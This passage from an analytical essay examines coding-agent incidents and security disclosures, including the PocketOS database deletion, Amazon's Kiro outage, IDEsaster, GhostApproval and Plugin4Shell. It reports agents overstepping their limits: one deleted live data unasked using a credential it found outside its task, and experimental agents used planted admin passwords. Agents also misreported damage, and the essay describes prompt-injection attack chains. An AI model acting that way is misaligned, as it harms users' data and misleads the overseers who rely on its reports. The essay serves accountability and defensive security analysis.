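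The right test of the user-error claim is to compare how many outages agents and human developers with equal access cause per change to a live system. Amazon would also need to sort the changes by risk, because engineers may give agents the easy work or, under time pressure, the work nobody wants. Records of near misses, such as deletions that a reviewer or limited permissions stopped, would also be useful because near misses are more common than outages and show more about what the agent tends to request.

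Counts of outages alone may be too small to show even a large difference between engineers and agents. Suppose, using invented figures, that engineers cause 10 outages in a million changes and agents cause two in 50,000. The agents' rate is four times as high. But at the engineers' rate, 50,000 changes would cause half an outage on average, and two or more about 9% of the time by chance. A company with these records could truthfully report no compelling evidence against its agents, but it would also have little evidence that they are safe.

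Published comparisons of AI-written and human-written code don't show whether the outage was user error. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a finding by CodeRabbit, which sells code review, that AI-written changes had about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written ones in a sample of 470. That figure covers faults in proposed code, while Kiro's reported mistake was an operation on a live system. CodeRabbit's David Loker told Nolan that companies can easily measure how much more code they produce with AI, but not its later effects.

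The result would also depend on which incidents Amazon counts as involving AI. In March 2026, after a series of outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that only one had involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Calling that human error is reasonable, but if Amazon classifies every such case that way, its records will contain few AI errors however bad the advice is. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting the document was written for. The removal could have been a factual correction or an attempt to protect the tools. A convincing study would define AI involvement before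 anyone looked at the incidents and have people outside the product teams apply the definition.

### Interests and the unpublished review

Amazon has obvious reasons to prefer "user error" as the explanation. It sells Kiro, had set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, and planned about $200 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on AI. Quinn, whose own business is helping companies reduce their AWS bills, couldn't recall AWS ever before publicly demanding that the newspaper correct its coverage of a routine disruption. But Amazon also sells the access controls that its engineers misconfigured, so this explanation is slightly embarrassing too, which makes it somewhat more believable.

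The newspaper's sources also had interests. Engineers don't want to be blamed for the mistakes of a tool that their managers press them to use, and some had told the Financial Times that they were reluctant to use it because of the risk of mistakes. Amazon had also announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October and January. The sources may still be right about the deletion, and four accounts are stronger evidence than one, but readers can't tell how many of the four saw the event or its records themselves.

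Amazon wrote an internal review of the December outage and, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, never released it. AWS publishes a full account of only about one incident a year, and this one was small, so the decision isn't suspicious in itself. The review might record what the engineer asked Kiro to do, whether a prompt appeared, and what Kiro's input contained about the environment. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who lost his website's live database while using Claude Code, published such details. Nolan reports that a set-up mistake on a new laptop had left the tool unable to distinguish the live system from duplicates it was supposed to remove. Grigorev had also let it plan and carry out the changes without the checks that should have stopped them. Readers can work out from his account what information the agent had and which safeguard was missing. For the AWS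 outage, only the excessive permissions and the lack of a second approval are reasonably clear.

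## The deletion of PocketOS's live database

Much more is publicly known about the deletion of PocketOS's live database in April 2026 than about the AWS outage. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. An agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, deleted the database while working on something else. The agent was using Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account on X the next day, and Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, replied with its own.

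According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning that a login didn't work as expected. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which is a virtual disk, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an access token, which serves as a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other operation in Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. The agent sent one delete command, and Railway carried it out immediately. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database, which was on the volume, along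 with its backups.

The agent apparently took the volume for a staging one. Crane doesn't explain how a staging task could reach live data, but *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, which Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab published before the incident, suggests a possible explanation. In its simplified code for deletions from Railway's dashboard, a volume can have a separate instance in each environment, and a deletion specifies both the volume and the environment. The command that Crane published specifies only the volume. If PocketOS's volume had one instance in staging and another in production, that command could have deleted both. Neither Crane nor Railway says that this happened.

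### The date and the recovery

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*. Crane wrote on a Saturday that it had happened the afternoon before, and Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, dates Crane's post to 25 April. Crane also mentions that Railway had advertised a product on 23 April, the day before the deletion. Cyber Security News, in *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday, and the article contradicts its own date by repeating the detail about Railway.

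On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data.

On Monday 27 April, Crane wrote that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes it as restored "apparently in full", and Railway says it was restored in full. Early articles that call three months of records permanently lost, including Jacobs's, are out of date. The harm was a weekend without those records and a lot of manual work for PocketOS and its customers.

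### The conditions and who controlled them

The table lists the conditions that together caused this harm. If any one of them had been different, PocketOS would probably have kept its database or restored it much sooner.

| Condition | Who controlled it | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete a volume and didn't ask first | Anthropic, through training; Cursor and PocketOS, through their written rules | What the agent had read about the volume |
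| The agent used a token from outside its task | Anthropic and Cursor | Whether any rule forbade this |
| The token was in a file that the agent could read | PocketOS | Who put it there |
| Cursor ran the command | Cursor, through its permission check; PocketOS, through its settings | Whether an approval prompt appeared |
| The token had authority to delete live storage | Railway, which designed the tokens; PocketOS, which created this one | Whether a narrower token would have helped |
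| The API deleted the volume without confirmation or delay | Railway | Nothing important |
| The backups became unavailable along with the volume | Railway | Whether they were erased or only hidden |
| PocketOS had no other recent backup | PocketOS | Why the last one was three months old |

Counting rows doesn't show who was most at fault, because anyone could split a row in two or merge it with its neighbour. It is also clearer for some rows than others that a change would have helped. Crane wants Railway to require confirmation before it deletes anything, such as typing the volume's name. Several commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, objected that an agent trying to delete a volume would simply supply the confirmation. They are right about a typed name, but a code sent to someone's phone, which Crane also suggests, would be harder to get around.

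A delay is safer because it works even if nobody notices the command in time to stop it. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, and the company extended this delay to the API after the incident. If the API had had it on 24 April, Crane could have undone the deletion even if the agent had made the same mistake.

### Crane's case and the companies' replies

Crane complains that Cursor advertised protection it didn't provide. He quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from destroying live systems. He had paid for the best model and written safety rules for the project. But these rules, like Cursor's own standing instructions, were text for the model to read, and Crane argues that such text is only advisory. He wants rules enforced in the API and the tokens, where the model can't disregard them. He also lists earlier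 complaints about Cursor, but gives no failure rate.

Crane's post doesn't mention whether Cursor showed an approval prompt before it ran the delete command, or whether someone had set it to run commands without one. A Hacker News commenter quotes a later message in which Crane says the agent was in Plan Mode, which is supposed to let it read and plan but not change anything until the user approves. If the agent was in Plan Mode, Cursor's harness failed at a basic task, but the quotation is second-hand and another commenter accused Crane of lying.

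Cursor did have a bug of this kind that spring. In a thread on its forum, *I can't believe this bug is back again*, a user reports that Opus 4.6 took an answer to a question about the plan as permission to start work, and asked to leave Plan Mode. Cursor recorded that the user had rejected the switch, then switched anyway. A Cursor employee replied that the company was already tracking similar bugs. The model was wrong to ask, but the harness overrode the refusal. Cursor's standing instructions had also encouraged the model to be "proactive" about changing modes, so the request didn't come purely from the model. Nobody in the thread connects the bug to PocketOS.

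Crane has a stronger case against Railway, and the company concedes much of it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab accepts that the API deleted volumes immediately, although the dashboard didn't. He disputes Crane's claim that every token had unlimited authority. He writes that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that the token used in the deletion covered the whole account. But he admits that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

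Crane therefore seems to be wrong that narrower tokens didn't exist, but a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab describes restrictions on where ordinary tokens work, but he mentions none that would allow domain changes while forbidding deletions. A token for managing the live service's domains has to work in the live environment, where it could presumably have deleted the volume too.

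Crane couldn't reach a recent backup when he needed one, and he and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane says they were on the deleted volume, and quotes a line in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the delete command made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. He doesn't say which copy the company used for the recovery.

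Many Hacker News commenters blamed Crane himself. He had left a powerful token where an agent could find it and had no recent backup outside Railway, and in his post he admitted no mistakes of his own. Crane replied in the thread that PocketOS had followed Cursor's rules, thought its keys were protected, and trusted the backups of a widely used provider. His position is understandable for a small company, but keeping a second backup elsewhere is long-standing advice that applies with or without AI.

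Neither Cursor nor Anthropic seems to have responded publicly in the first days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company after the recovery, and Live Science was still waiting for Anthropic's answer when it published *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Crane left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article.

### Could it have happened without an agent?

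Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost live data through the same API command. In *Postgress volume lost*, a request on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the wrong one of two conflicting volumes. The customer wrote in the first person and mentioned no agent. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour delay applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

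The missing delay was therefore dangerous whether or not a model was involved. When Railway introduced the delay on its dashboard, it blamed accidental deletions on the tools rather than the user's skill. After the PocketOS incident, Railway put more emphasis on the agent, writing in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that a person hesitates before a bad command, while an agent "calls the next tool". Railway gives no figures to support the comparison, and the customer who deleted the wrong volume evidently didn't hesitate long enough to catch the mistake.

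But that customer had a reason to delete one of two volumes and picked the wrong one. According to Crane, the task at PocketOS didn't require deleting anything. The agent came up with the deletion itself, then looked for a credential that would allow it. Most employees would know that finding a colleague's credential doesn't give them permission to use it.

An experiment on small models suggests that this behaviour isn't unique to one agent. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave agents database tasks with limited permissions and planted an administrator's password in one of the tables. The agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused one of their commands. That is rare, but in most trials the agent never saw the password. Qwen3.5-9B used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it (29%), and Gemma-4-12B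 did so in 4 of 34 (12%).

These models are far weaker than Opus 4.6, so their rates are weak evidence of how often Opus would do the same. The researchers also made this count after seeing their first results, and the trials are too few to show that the two models differ. Still, the pattern resembles Crane's account. An agent meets an obstacle, finds a credential that nobody gave it for the task, and sometimes uses it. No outsider had planted an instruction in either case, so this is a weakness of propensity.

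### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, that it hadn't checked this or read Railway's documentation, and that it had "violated every principle I was given". Crane treats the reply as an admission on the record, and many news outlets did the same in their headlines. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, cautioned that Crane's account isn't wholly reliable because it depends so heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself.

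The reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model had no record of the computation that led to the delete command, apart from any reasoning it had written down at the time. When Crane asked his question, the model's input presumably contained the earlier commands and their results, the safety rules, and a question from a user who had just lost his database. The model generated a plausible answer to that input, and an apology that goes through the rules one by one would be likely whatever the real cause was.

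The confession itself gives another reason for caution. The rule it quotes on destructive actions forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. The agent certainly acted against the purpose of the rule, but "violated every principle" sounds more like contrition than an accurate account of which rules applied.

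Some Hacker News commenters defended models' explanations of their own actions. One pointed out that models which write out their reasoning can reread it later in the same session. This is a fair point, but the written reasoning is then better evidence than the explanation, and Crane's post doesn't include it. Another said that models' explanations agree with independent analysis more often than chance, but gave no data. Others compared the confession to experiments in which people whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated invented reasons for their own actions. The comparison is a good reason to check what people say about their motives too, but it doesn't make the agent's statement more reliable.

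The confession is still useful as a list of things to check. An investigator could use the session log to see whether the agent opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume before deleting it. To find out why it deleted the volume, the investigator could rerun the session many times from just before the command with one change, such as an added line saying that the volume holds live data. If the deletions stopped, missing information was part of the cause. A model that still deleted the volume would have a more serious problem than a wrong guess.

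Agents can also be wrong about the damage. Kaya and colleagues recount that in July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a founder's live database and told him that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback then restored the data. In the researchers' own experiment, the agent left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials in which it caused damage, usually because it ran out of turns before it could report. Of the reports the agents wrote, at least 4% missed or denied the change. Both figures are minimums because the scoring accepted some misleading reports.

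### Two later deletions

In July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5, a later model, wiped a live database while a developer was working on a personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the developer's Reddit post. The agent had a direct connection to the database and permission to run commands and fix problems with its structure. It used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of that structure. To do this, Prisma needs a "shadow database", a disposable one that it wipes at the start of each run. The agent gave Prisma the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma reset all 22 tables, deleting users, reviews and other content. The developer could recover most of the information from backups and other sources.

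Here the agent didn't have to look for a credential, because the developer had given it one. It promptly told the developer that the database was gone and that it was at fault. That statement is easier to trust than the PocketOS confession, because the tables were visibly empty and the command showed which database the agent had used.

Will Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls such cases tool failures, not really agent failures. He leads the engineering team for Prisma's open-source software and was announcing a version without a shadow database, so he had a product to promote. But he was also criticising his own company's earlier design, which, without asking, wiped whatever database it was given. The documentation warned users not to give it the live one. A careful engineer would have known this or looked it up, and the agent could have too.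 Madden also concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the database's password from connecting directly and running any command.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, a summary of a TechRadar article, describes the September 2026 case, in which an agent was repairing software for analysing stock-options data. While rebuilding a test environment, the agent came across junctions, which are Windows folders that point to folders elsewhere. It treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live files and deleted about 48,000 of them in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's git repository so badly that the file history was unrecoverable, and there was no remote backup. A badly written clean-up script could make the same mistake, and a remote backup would have protected the project against either.

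In all three cases the agent was trying to remove something it treated as disposable, and it could reach live data. At PocketOS the agent went outside its task to get the access it needed to delete the data, whereas in the July and September cases it already had that access.

### Have stronger models removed this kind of error?

Such errors were still happening in July 2026, when Opus 5 wiped a live database that it mistook for a temporary one. One case can't show whether they have become rarer, since these incidents became public only because someone lost data and posted about it. The September case doesn't help answer that question, because SC Media UK doesn't name the model.

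Kaya and colleagues cite SABER, a benchmark for coding agents on which every model tested took harmful actions in more than 54% of cases. The rate changed little between models with 9 billion and 397 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Kaya and colleagues also found no clear effect of size in their own smaller comparison. But developers also improve models by training them differently, so these results don't rule out progress from one generation to the next.

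More capability could also make some accidents more likely. A stronger model should be better at recognising a live database, but the PocketOS agent needed skill to delete one. It had to find the token, work out what the token was for and write a valid command. A weaker agent might have stopped at the credential mismatch and asked for help.

The experiment by Kaya and colleagues gives this idea mixed support. With default permissions, their models completed only about a fifth of ordinary tasks on MongoDB, one of the database systems tested, and permanently lost original records in 5 of 432 trials. They also did poorly at ordinary tasks on another system, Valkey, but lost original records there in 48 of 432 trials. One short command can empty a whole Valkey database, so an agent needs little skill to destroy the data.

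## Security flaws in the products: IDEsaster, GhostApproval and Plugin4Shell

Flaws in the products are easier to study than the PocketOS deletion, which nobody can replay with a different model. A researcher can trigger the same product flaw repeatedly and find out which part has to fail. Three disclosures between December 2025 and September 2026 cover most of the well-known coding assistants. The IDEsaster attack can't start until someone misleads the model, while the model plays no part in Plugin4Shell. GhostApproval lies between them, and the vendors disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability.

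### IDEsaster and the editor around the agent

Most programmers work in an integrated development environment (IDE), a code editor that can also run programs, check for errors and store settings for each project. Cursor and Windsurf are IDEs with a built-in agent, while assistants such as GitHub Copilot can work inside an existing IDE. Security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months attacking both kinds of product. According to the security news site The Hacker News (2025), Marzouk found more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of which received CVEs. Several of the attacks worked on every product tested, which Marzouk called the most surprising result.

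IDEsaster attacks begin with prompt injection. The misled agent then does something that the harness approves automatically, such as changing a file in the project folder. The editor reads some of those files as settings, which can cause it to start a helper program or fetch a document from the web. An attacker can therefore use the agent to change the settings and make the editor run a program of the attacker's choice or send out private data. These attacks use legitimate features of the editor, whereas earlier ones mostly relied on a faulty tool or on changes to the agent's own configuration.

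Marzouk blames the makers of AI editors for effectively leaving the editor out of their threat models, which describe the attackers and situations a product is supposed to withstand. They treated the editor's features as "inherently safe because they've been there for years". Those features were reasonably safe as long as the user was the one changing the settings, but once an agent can change them, so can anyone who misleads the agent.

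This is a good description of an engineering mistake, and the kind of hazard analysis that McDermid and colleagues recommend would probably have caught it. An analyst would have gone through the editor's features and asked what each one does if the agent's edits are hostile. The number of affected products is less impressive than it looks, though. Resilient Cyber, a security podcast and newsletter, describes the whole class of flaw as rooted in a base layer that the editors share. If several products inherit the same feature from the same code, their failures aren't independent, and a count of products partly measures how popular that code is. (Marzouk now works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and so has an affected product of its own.)

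The complete IDEsaster attack requires a model because it begins with prompt injection, but the second half, in which the editor acts on changed settings, does not. The editor would do the same thing if a script made the change, or if a programmer copied it from a malicious web page. The attack depends on both the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and the editor's trust in its own settings files, so the failure comes from both the model and the system around it, though a system that is safe only if nobody ever misleads the model is poorly designed.

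The remedies are mostly outside the model. Two of the main groups of attacks work only if the harness lets the agent write files without asking, which The Hacker News says is the default for files inside the project. A harness that asked before changing the few files that control the editor would stop those attacks and still let the agent edit code freely. Marzouk advises makers to apply least privilege to the agent's tools, run commands in a sandbox, reduce the number of places where planted text can get in, and strengthen the standing instructions. Only the last of these acts on the model. According to the article, the response to some of the attacks on Claude Code was a security warning, which doesn't change the editor's behaviour and relies on the user to avoid untrustworthy projects.

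### GhostApproval and the wrong name in the prompt

In July 2026 the cloud security company Wiz published a flaw that is harder to attribute to either the model or the system around it. The flaw involves symbolic links, which are file system entries that redirect to another file, so a program that writes to the link changes that other file. Attackers have used these links for decades to make programs write where they shouldn't. The agent that deleted 48,000 files in September 2026 made a similar mistake with Windows junctions, though no attacker was involved.

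Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a project that contains a link named like a harmless settings file. The link leads to a sensitive file outside the project, such as one that controls who can log in to the computer. The project's instructions ask the agent to edit the settings file. If the agent makes that edit, the attacker may be able to take over the machine. Wiz found versions of the problem in six assistants. Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity showed the user the name of the link instead of the file that would change. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf wrote to the file before letting the user reject the change. Augment didn't ask for approval at all, and it also read files through links.

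The model first contributes by following the project's instructions. This is a mild kind of susceptibility, because in Wiz's scenario the user has told the agent to set up the project or follow its introductory notes. Such notes often include changes to settings, and a model that refused all of them would be no help with setup. As in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, the request looks innocent and only its destination makes it harmful.

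In several of Wiz's tests of Claude Code, Amazon Q and Augment, however, the model's written reasoning identified the link or the sensitive file behind it, and the agent proceeded anyway. Wiz sums up the Claude Code case as "The agent knew. The user didn't." That fairly describes where the information was, and it counts against the model as well as the prompt, because the model should have told the user what the file really was before asking for approval. Wiz gives examples but no rates, so we don't know how often the model identifies such a link, or how often it stops when it does. Wiz also attributes the same sentence of reasoning to Claude Code in one place and to Augment in another. It quotes a second sentence from Claude Code to the same effect, so the point holds even if one attribution is a mistake.

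The harness could find the real destination without the model, because any program can use the operating system to look up where a link leads. If a script used an affected harness to write to the link, the user would see the same misleading prompt, or no prompt. The flaw in the approval check therefore doesn't depend on a model, though the attack needs someone or something to carry out the project's instructions. A person following them by hand would probably be as easy to fool if the file's name were the only clue.

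The official records describe the flaw in the same way. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) calls it a missing check on links in the software that supports Amazon Q, and doesn't mention the model. NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a subtler error in Cursor. Before writing to a file, Cursor tried to find the file's true location to confirm that it was inside the project. If it couldn't, it used the location it had started with and wrote without approval. A security engineer would normally want Cursor to block the write when it couldn't complete the check.

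Wiz recommends that harnesses determine the real destination of a write before requesting approval, warn the user if it is outside the project, and write nothing until the user agrees. None of this requires a better model. After the fix, the model may still follow the hostile instructions and request the edit, but the user can see which file it would change. An accurate approval prompt will help little if the user approves nearly everything. A classifier that reviews actions in the user's place also needs the real destination to judge a write properly.

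### How the six vendors responded

Wiz reported the problem to the vendors between February and March 2026. The table shows the vendors' positions as of 8 July, when Wiz published its findings.

| Product | What the user saw in Wiz's tests | Did the vendor accept a vulnerability? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button after the write | Yes, with a CVE | Fixed in May |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name | Yes, with a CVE under consideration | Fixed in May |
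| Cursor | A proposed edit with the link's name | Yes, with a CVE | Fixed by June |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | No | Warning added, in February according to Anthropic |
| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged the report only | None announced |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons after the write | Acknowledged the report only | None announced |

Anthropic treated the risk as the user's responsibility. It told Wiz that the scenario was outside its threat model because the user must first confirm that they trust the project folder, and then approves the edit. It closed the report the day after receiving it. On 7 July the company added that, after an internal review, it had shipped a warning about links in version 2.1.32 of Claude Code on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report.

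The dates are hard to reconcile. Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected, and mentions the warning only in versions 2.1.173 and later. The first warning may have missed some cases, or Wiz may have recorded the wrong version. Oddly, in its February reply, as Wiz quotes it, Anthropic argued about responsibility without mentioning that a warning already existed. If Anthropic's dates are right, the company had decided the problem was worth fixing before it declined to call it a vulnerability.

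Wiz has conflicts of interest in judging the vendors. Google owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes, and is one of the vendors Wiz praises for its response. Wiz also sells software that detects this kind of attack. It writes that "the majority of vendors" treated the finding as a vulnerability and fixed it, but by its own table three of the six had done so, or three of the four that had given a real answer. Wiz calls the three repairs prompt, although each took about three months. Still, the vendors' own records confirm the flaw in Amazon Q and Cursor, and Anthropic mainly disputes what to call Claude Code's behaviour, rather than whether it occurs.

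### What counts as a vulnerability in an agent

Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* presents the disagreement as an unsettled design question about whether the tool should protect users from a deceptive project or leave that to their judgement. Anthropic's position has some merit, because a program that runs other people's code can't promise safety to someone who opens a hostile project and agrees to everything. If every bad outcome in such a project counted as a vulnerability, the maker would also be responsible for which projects its customers choose to open.

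The two acts of consent in Anthropic's reply aren't equally good, though. Users who trust a folder accept a general risk, but they may reasonably expect later prompts to limit it. Approving an edit covers only the file that the prompt names, so if the harness changes a different file, the user hasn't agreed to that change. Wiz makes this objection, and it seems decisive for the approved edit. It is less decisive for the trusted folder, because some products treat that trust as permission for nearly anything inside the folder.

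AWS, by contrast, took responsibility for a flaw that could be exploited only if the user had agreed to trust the project. The flaw, covered in the same bulletin as GhostApproval, let commands in a project's configuration run automatically when the user opened the project. AWS gave it a CVE and fixed it.

In February, the security company Cato Networks (2026) told Cursor about a related attack, in which a misled agent could write through a link to a file outside the project and so disable the sandbox. Cursor rejected the report four days later because its threat model didn't cover the misuse of outside tools connected through MCP. It later reopened the case, which led to a CVE that Cato and Wiz both cite. The attack relied on an ordinary connection to a well-known service, so Cursor's original position would have excluded from its threat model one of the usual ways for a stranger's text to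 reach an agent.

A similar disagreement can arise over software that many products share. Tom's Hardware describes a flaw in the official MCP development kits that could let a user's input run as a command. The article calls this a design choice and says that every developer who builds on the kits inherits it by default. OX Security's research on the affected products led to at least ten CVEs rated high or critical. Each product's maker can add its own check, but the next developer to use the kits starts with the same problem. If the kits' behaviour counts as a design choice, the CVE records will list the flaws under the products rather than the kits.

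A narrower test would avoid much of the argument about trust. A harness has a vulnerability if it fails to enforce a limit that its maker tells users it enforces. By this test, it is a vulnerability if the prompt names one file while the harness changes another, even in a folder the user trusts. An accurately described edit that the user approves without thinking isn't one, although it may be a good reason to redesign the prompt. The test's weakness is that a maker could pass it by promising very little. In Wiz's tests, Augment showed no prompt and so displayed nothing false, yet its behaviour was worse.

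These decisions also affect the evidence for the two explanations, because a CVE exists only if someone accepts that a flaw deserves one. A vendor that classes a weakness as the user's responsibility may therefore have fewer CVEs than one that admits the same weakness and fixes it. Of the six products in Wiz's study, only two had a CVE for GhostApproval at publication. Counting CVEs would miss most of the problem and make AWS and Cursor look worse than Augment.

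### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked plugin

Coding agents can install plugins, add-ons that give them new tools or instructions. A marketplace lists the plugins and where to download each one. An author could replace a good plugin with a malicious one after its review, so a marketplace can pin a plugin to the reviewed version. The pin is a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one exact state of the code in git. The user should then get the reviewed code even if the author changes the plugin later.

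AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned version but never checked that the code they received matched it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository (its online code store) could exploit an ambiguity in how git looks up names to supply different code, and the agent would still report the right version. The attacker might be a dishonest author or someone who had taken over the author's account, and the attack could work even if the marketplace was honest.

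The attack required no decision by the model. The harness downloads and installs the plugin, and the plugin's code can run with the user's access even if the model never reads it. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" and says it requires no action by the victim. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, a German-language blog post, adds that automatic updates must be on. In either case, the victim must already have a plugin from that repository or install one. An attacker could also use the false plugin to give the model misleading instructions, but this second attack would be unnecessary.

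Of the three disclosures, Plugin4Shell most clearly shows a flaw that could occur without a model. Any program that downloads add-ons without checking them could have the same bug. An assistant whose model nobody could mislead would still install the wrong code. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line that compares the code on the disk with the pinned version and stops if they differ. This is close to an ideal controlled comparison, because the fix removes the flaw and leaves the model unchanged.

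The four vendors use different models but left out the same check, which is also hard to explain by a weakness in any one model. AIR calls it "a single mistake repeated across the industry", which is right about the missing check, although the bug took a slightly different form in Gemini CLI. AIR's claim to have found the agent ecosystem's first supply-chain vulnerability is harder to accept. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they get from others, and AIR says its own earlier research showed how attackers could take over 925 add-ons already in use on about 134,000 agents. AIR also sells a marketplace and a filter for add-ons, and says customers of these products were safe.

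The vendors' responses were less public than those to GhostApproval. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages in late September:

- Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, which came out on 16 June, but the release notes don't mention the repair.
- OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0 and listed the new check in its public record of changes.
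- Microsoft had no reported fix for Copilot.
- Google told AIR in August that it was retiring Gemini CLI and wouldn't repair it.

Digital Matters found no CVE for the flaw and no security notice from any of the four. A customer who updates Claude Code only when the release notes list a security fix would have had no reason to install this fix until AIR disclosed the flaw three months later. According to GitHub's documentation, later changes in the repository didn't affect pinned plugins. Copilot didn't enforce that documented limit, so it fails the narrower test above.

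Other flaws of this sort have depended little or not at all on the model. The Hacker News article on IDEsaster mentions one in Codex, which ran certain commands from a project's configuration at start-up without asking for permission. This happened before the user had typed a request, so it didn't depend on any decision by the model. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws through which a project's git configuration could run commands in seven agents. Four were still unpatched when the article appeared. An agent may have to use git to trigger such a flaw, but a harmless request is enough, and the model doesn't have to be misled.

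### Do speed and access make these flaws worse?

One remaining objection is that a bug in a coding agent is more serious than the same bug in an ordinary program, because agents act fast and have broad access. Trent (2026) argues along these lines in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*. Agents inherit the programmer's privileges, load material from strangers and may act with little or no human review, so Trent recommends treating them as untrusted code that an adversary can steer.

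The point about access is true, but it applies to much more than agents. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, says that a compromised agent with full developer permissions has the same "blast radius" as a compromised developer workstation. A malicious extension for an ordinary editor can also run under the programmer's account and read the programmer's files. In Plugin4Shell, AIR stresses that a plugin inherits everything the employee can reach, but so do many other programs the employee installs. Least privilege would reduce the harm in all these cases.

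Speed matters more, partly because a faster agent encounters hostile material more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one outside file in 10,000 contains an attack that works on a certain harness. A programmer who opens 20 outside files a day would encounter an attack about every 500 days, while an agent that opens 500 a day would encounter one about every 20 days. The agent's speed makes the bug more urgent to fix, but once the maker repairs the harness, the attack fails at either speed.

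There is some evidence that a reference to the wrong package or domain can quickly lead a machine to run untrusted code. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a scan of 8,265 files that websites provide for AI models to read. Of these, 120 pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and supplied harmless test packages, and within an hour a machine somewhere had run one. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and many programmers probably also install packages from instructions without checking who owns them.

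Speed also weakens a safeguard that older designs assumed. The features behind IDEsaster were tolerable partly because a person changed the settings, slowly and usually for a reason. Links were less dangerous when outsiders couldn't easily create them on someone else's computer. Cato argues that a misled agent removes this obstacle and gives the attacker a "bridgehead" inside the machine. The model therefore makes an old bug more urgent and also gives outsiders a way to reach features that were never designed to be exposed to them, so part of the danger comes from adding a model. This argument applies much less to Plugin4Shell, where the installer would fetch the wrong code just as fast without a model.

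The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* contrasts the industry's worries about dangerous models with flaws in agents that put businesses at risk now, but the two concerns overlap more than this contrast suggests. The official record of Cursor's flaw names "a malicious agent" as the attacker, and the harness cannot distinguish a model misled by a stranger from one that went wrong by itself. Correctly checking a file's real location would stop the write in both cases.

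## Instructions hidden in project files

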